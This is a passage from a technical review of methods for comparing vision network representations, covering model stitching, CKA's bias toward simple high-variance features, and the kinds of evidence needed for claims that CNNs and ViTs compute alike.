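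Conwell and colleagues found that CNNs and ViTs with matched training predict human brain scans about equally well. This could mean that both architectures converge on a principle that the brain also uses. But the experiment with known networks suggests that the scores are similar only because regression often can't distinguish the architectures. Another possible explanation, from Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2026) in *Representation Biases*, is that simple or common features dominate the representations of all these models because any objective would lead a network to learn them.

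Other work also suggests that networks with similar brain scores can process images very differently. *Brain Decodes Deep Nets* (2024) mapped which features of a network best predicted the response at each location in the brain. Networks with the same architecture but different objectives and training data arranged their intermediate computations very differently, even when their overall scores were similar. In CLIP, the order of the layers followed the hierarchy of visual areas, while networks trained for classification or segmentation departed from it in unexpected ways. Because objective and training data varied together, these comparisons can't separate their effects.

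### Stitching networks together

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. The researcher joins the lower layers of network $B$ to the upper layers of network $A$ through a simple trainable layer $s$, and keeps everything else fixed. The stitching penalty at layer $\ell$ is

$$\min_{s}\; \mathcal{L}\big(A_{>\ell} \circ s \circ B_{\le \ell}\big) - \mathcal{L}(A)$$

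where $\mathcal{L}$ is the test error. If $A$ misclassifies 25% of images and the stitched network misclassifies 27%, the penalty is two percentage points. In a CNN, $s$ is usually a linear map that treats every position in the image the same way, so it can recombine features but not do much new processing.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, used model stitching to compare supervised and self-supervised networks. On CIFAR-10, CKA between a supervised ResNet-18 and one trained with SimCLR ranged from 0.35 to 0.9, depending on the layer. Yet stitching them together lowered accuracy by at most 3 percentage points, about the same as stitching two supervised networks with different starting weights. On ImageNet, stitching ResNet-50s trained with SimCLR, SwAV and DINO into a supervised ResNet-50 lowered accuracy by at most 5 points.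 Stitching at the later layers of an untrained network caused a large drop, which suggests that the stitching layer was not simply learning the task itself.

Bansal and colleagues see this as support for what they call the "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations. Wu and colleagues reach nearly the opposite interpretation, although both studies include DINO and SwAV ResNet-50s.

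Two representations can have a low CKA score and still a low stitching penalty, because CKA counts every direction in a representation, while stitching ignores directions the upper layers don't need. Bansal and colleagues give the example of adding 1,000 coordinates of random noise to a representation. If the original has ten independent dimensions and every coordinate has the same variance, linear CKA between the original and the enlarged version is $10/\sqrt{10 \times 1010}$, or about 0.10. The stitching penalty is zero, because the stitch can discard the noise.

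Bansal and colleagues stitched only networks of the same architecture, in some cases with different widths, so these experiments can't show whether CNNs and Transformers converge. They note that stitching different architectures requires a careful choice of stitching layer.

### Why successful stitching is weak evidence

Later work found that a trained stitch can succeed even when the two representations have little in common. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) extended the method to layers of different shapes. In small ResNets, they could feed the output of a late layer of one network into a much earlier layer of another and still get high accuracy. They suspected that the stitch was producing a representation that happened to work but differed from the one the upper layers normally receive.

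Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested this with ten ResNet-18s and ten small ViTs trained on CIFAR-10. Any reasonable measure should find that a layer is most similar to itself. It should ideally also pass Kornblith and colleagues' test of matching each layer with its counterpart in a separately trained copy. The table shows how often each method succeeded:

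| Method | Itself, ResNet | Itself, ViT | Counterpart, ResNet | Counterpart, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitch trained to classify | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Stitch fitted to the activations | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

Researchers usually train the stitch to classify, as Bansal and colleagues did. Balogh and Jelasity found that this tends to produce activations unlike any that the upper layers normally receive, although those layers still classify them correctly. Fitting the stitch to reproduce the receiving network's own activations avoids this problem. No method matched layers between ViTs well, so stitching results for ViTs need particular caution.

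Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) report the most damaging results in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They trained one network to recognise handwritten digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, so that only shape was useful, and another on plain patches of colour. They then stitched the two together using images in which each digit always had the same background colour. The stitched network was more accurate than the digit network alone, although its lower half had learned only about colour and its upper half only about shape.

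Smith and colleagues even replaced the lower half with simulated activations. They drew ten random vectors, one for each class, and added random variation to each. These activations also stitched successfully into the digit network. Successful stitching therefore shows that the lower layers separate the classes in a form that a simple map can pass on, but it does not show that the two networks use the same information, let alone the same procedure.

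In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) propose a stricter test that also checks what each network ignores. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the lower network represents the result almost exactly as it represents the original. They then train the stitch to reproduce the upper network's responses to these synthetic images, and test it on ordinary images. If the upper network depends on something that the lower one ignores, its responses to the synthetic images will be misleading and the stitch will fail.

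Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched four ResNet-18s into the same supervised network: that network itself, a second supervised network with different starting weights, a SimCLR network, and one that had learned to classify images by a coloured pixel added to each. Ordinary stitching gave high similarity in the deep layers for all four. In the stricter test, similarity fell more sharply for each successive network, reaching chance for the one that relied on the coloured pixel. Only the stricter test showed that the SimCLR network was less compatible with the original network than the second supervised network was.

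This brings the stitching results closer to those of the surveys that separate supervised from self-supervised models. But the synthetic images may look nothing like photographs, so two networks could fail the stricter test and still process natural images similarly. Athanasiadis and colleagues also point out that there is no ground truth for functional similarity, so nobody can yet say which version of the test measures it most faithfully.

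### When simple features dominate

Lampinen and colleagues examine a more basic problem, which is that the high-variance features that dominate measures such as CKA may not be the ones that matter most to what a network computes. Their main example, from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), uses networks small enough that researchers know exactly what the networks compute.

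Each network receives 32 binary inputs and has two tasks. The easy task is to report the value of one input, and the hard task is to report whether an odd number of four other inputs are on. The network learns both perfectly, including on new data, and its last layer reads out both answers in the same way. Yet the easy feature explains over 50% of the variance in the penultimate layer, while the hard feature explains only about 5%.

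A simplified calculation shows what this does to a similarity score. Suppose a network represents the easy feature with variance 50 and the hard one with variance 5, and leave out everything else. Its linear CKA with a network that represents only the easy feature is

$$\frac{50}{\sqrt{50^2 + 5^2}} \approx 0.995$$

The similarity to a network that represents only the hard feature is $5/\sqrt{50^2 + 5^2}$, or about 0.10. By this measure, the network that does both tasks is nearly identical to one that represents only the easy feature and can do only one of them.

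RSA gave similar results for the real networks, which included both problem cases. Networks trained on both tasks looked very similar to those trained only on the easy task, although the two groups computed different functions. They looked very different from networks trained only on the hard task. Those hard-task networks did not look particularly similar even to one another, although they all computed the same function.

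Lampinen and colleagues give two main reasons for the imbalance. The first is that networks tend to learn simple features earlier, and features learned earlier take up more variance. Training the network on the hard task beforehand reduced the gap. The second is that networks can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways, each with different intermediate steps, so the variance spreads over more dimensions. Some of the dissimilarity between the networks trained on the hard task may therefore reflect real differences in procedure.

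For vision models, this weakens both inferences. A family could cluster because its objective gives the same simple features high variance in every member, while the members compute everything else differently. Models from different families could also seem to converge because they all learn the same simple features. Lampinen and colleagues raise this as one explanation for convergence. Their more optimistic explanation is that real constraints on efficient computation or learning push systems towards the same solutions, and similarity scores alone aren't enough to distinguish the two.

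Combining more measures would not necessarily help. Lampinen and colleagues note that soft matching is also vulnerable, because it relies on correlations between units, which variance also affects. It is unclear how serious the problem is in ImageNet models, where features are not so neatly divided into easy and hard. But the original experiments found similar biases in CNNs and Transformers, so the effect is not limited to one small network.

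### What a claim about computation needs

Some conclusions do follow from clusters and similarity scores, but claims about computation need other kinds of evidence:

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A model's family is detectable from its representation | Correct identification, above chance, of models left out of the analysis |
| A design choice affects similarity under a given measure | Repeated runs of networks that differ only in that choice |
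| Two networks rely on the same features | Similar effects when researchers alter those features in each network |
| Two networks use the same procedure | A match between the circuits that produce the features |
| A principle explains the families | Correct predictions about new models where rival explanations predict something else |

Existing surveys largely support the conclusion that family is detectable, particularly for supervised CNNs and supervised ViTs. Matched networks, such as the ResNet-50s that Luthra and colleagues trained with different losses, are evidence that the objective affects similarity. We can draw both conclusions without knowing how the networks compute, but they apply only to the measure, layer and images the researchers used.

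Designed images can help to show which features a network relies on. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-50 to tell closed outlines from open ones, and it reached 99.95% accuracy. BagNet-33, a related network that uses only patches of 33 by 33 pixels, reached nearly 90% on the same task, seemingly by detecting loose line ends next to short edges. People are thought to trace the whole outline, but the ResNet-50's accuracy does not show that it does the same, because a network can do the task fairly well without tracing.

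Funke and colleagues then tested both networks on altered images. The ResNet performed almost at chance after some changes in line width or colour that would hardly trouble a person. When the distracting lines had shorter segments, BagNet failed and the ResNet did well, so the two networks were probably using different strategies. Han and colleagues recommend similar tests for architectures. For example, images in which the correct response depends on how distant parts interact might distinguish a network with only local connections from one that combines the whole image.

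Intervening on features is a more direct test. Researchers could find a direction $v$, of length one, that encodes background colour at an intermediate layer, and remove it from each representation $z$:

$$z' = z - (z^\top v)\,v$$

They would attach the same kind of classifier to each network and record which decisions change. Suppose removing this feature changed many of the same decisions in a DINO ResNet and a DINO ViT but few in a supervised ResNet, and removing random directions with the same variance had little effect. That would be much better evidence of a shared strategy than a cluster is.

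Interventions have limits too. Researchers usually choose which features to alter with regression, principal components or clustering, so they may never test an important feature with low variance. Lampinen and colleagues also warn that a strong intervention on one feature can overwhelm the contribution of others. Such an intervention can confirm that a feature matters without showing that it is the only one that does.

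Even if two networks rely on the same features, they may compute them differently. Comparing their circuits means tracing a feature back through each network to find which earlier features contribute to it and how they combine. A ResNet and a ViT might both detect a dog's head by detecting eyes and a snout and then checking their relative positions. They would then share a procedure, even though the ResNet uses convolution and the ViT uses attention. If the ViT relied mainly on fur texture instead, the procedures would differ, even if the final representations were very similar.

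Predicting which cluster a new model will join is a good test of a proposed principle because the prediction can be wrong. Wu and colleagues' sample contains no self-supervised Swin. If view matching outweighs architecture, a Swin trained with DINO should cluster with the DINO and MoCo models rather than the supervised Swins. Researchers could register this prediction, the similarity measure and the clustering method before training the network.

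A correct prediction would support a rule about which models group together, but it wouldn't explain why they do. Suppose the explanation is that view-matching networks discard whatever their augmentations change. Then a DINO network trained without colour augmentations should retain more colour information and move away from the other DINO models, even though its loss is the same. The simpler rule, that models with the same loss cluster together, predicts that it will stay with them. If it did stay, the cluster would still be real, but the explanation would be wrong or incomplete.
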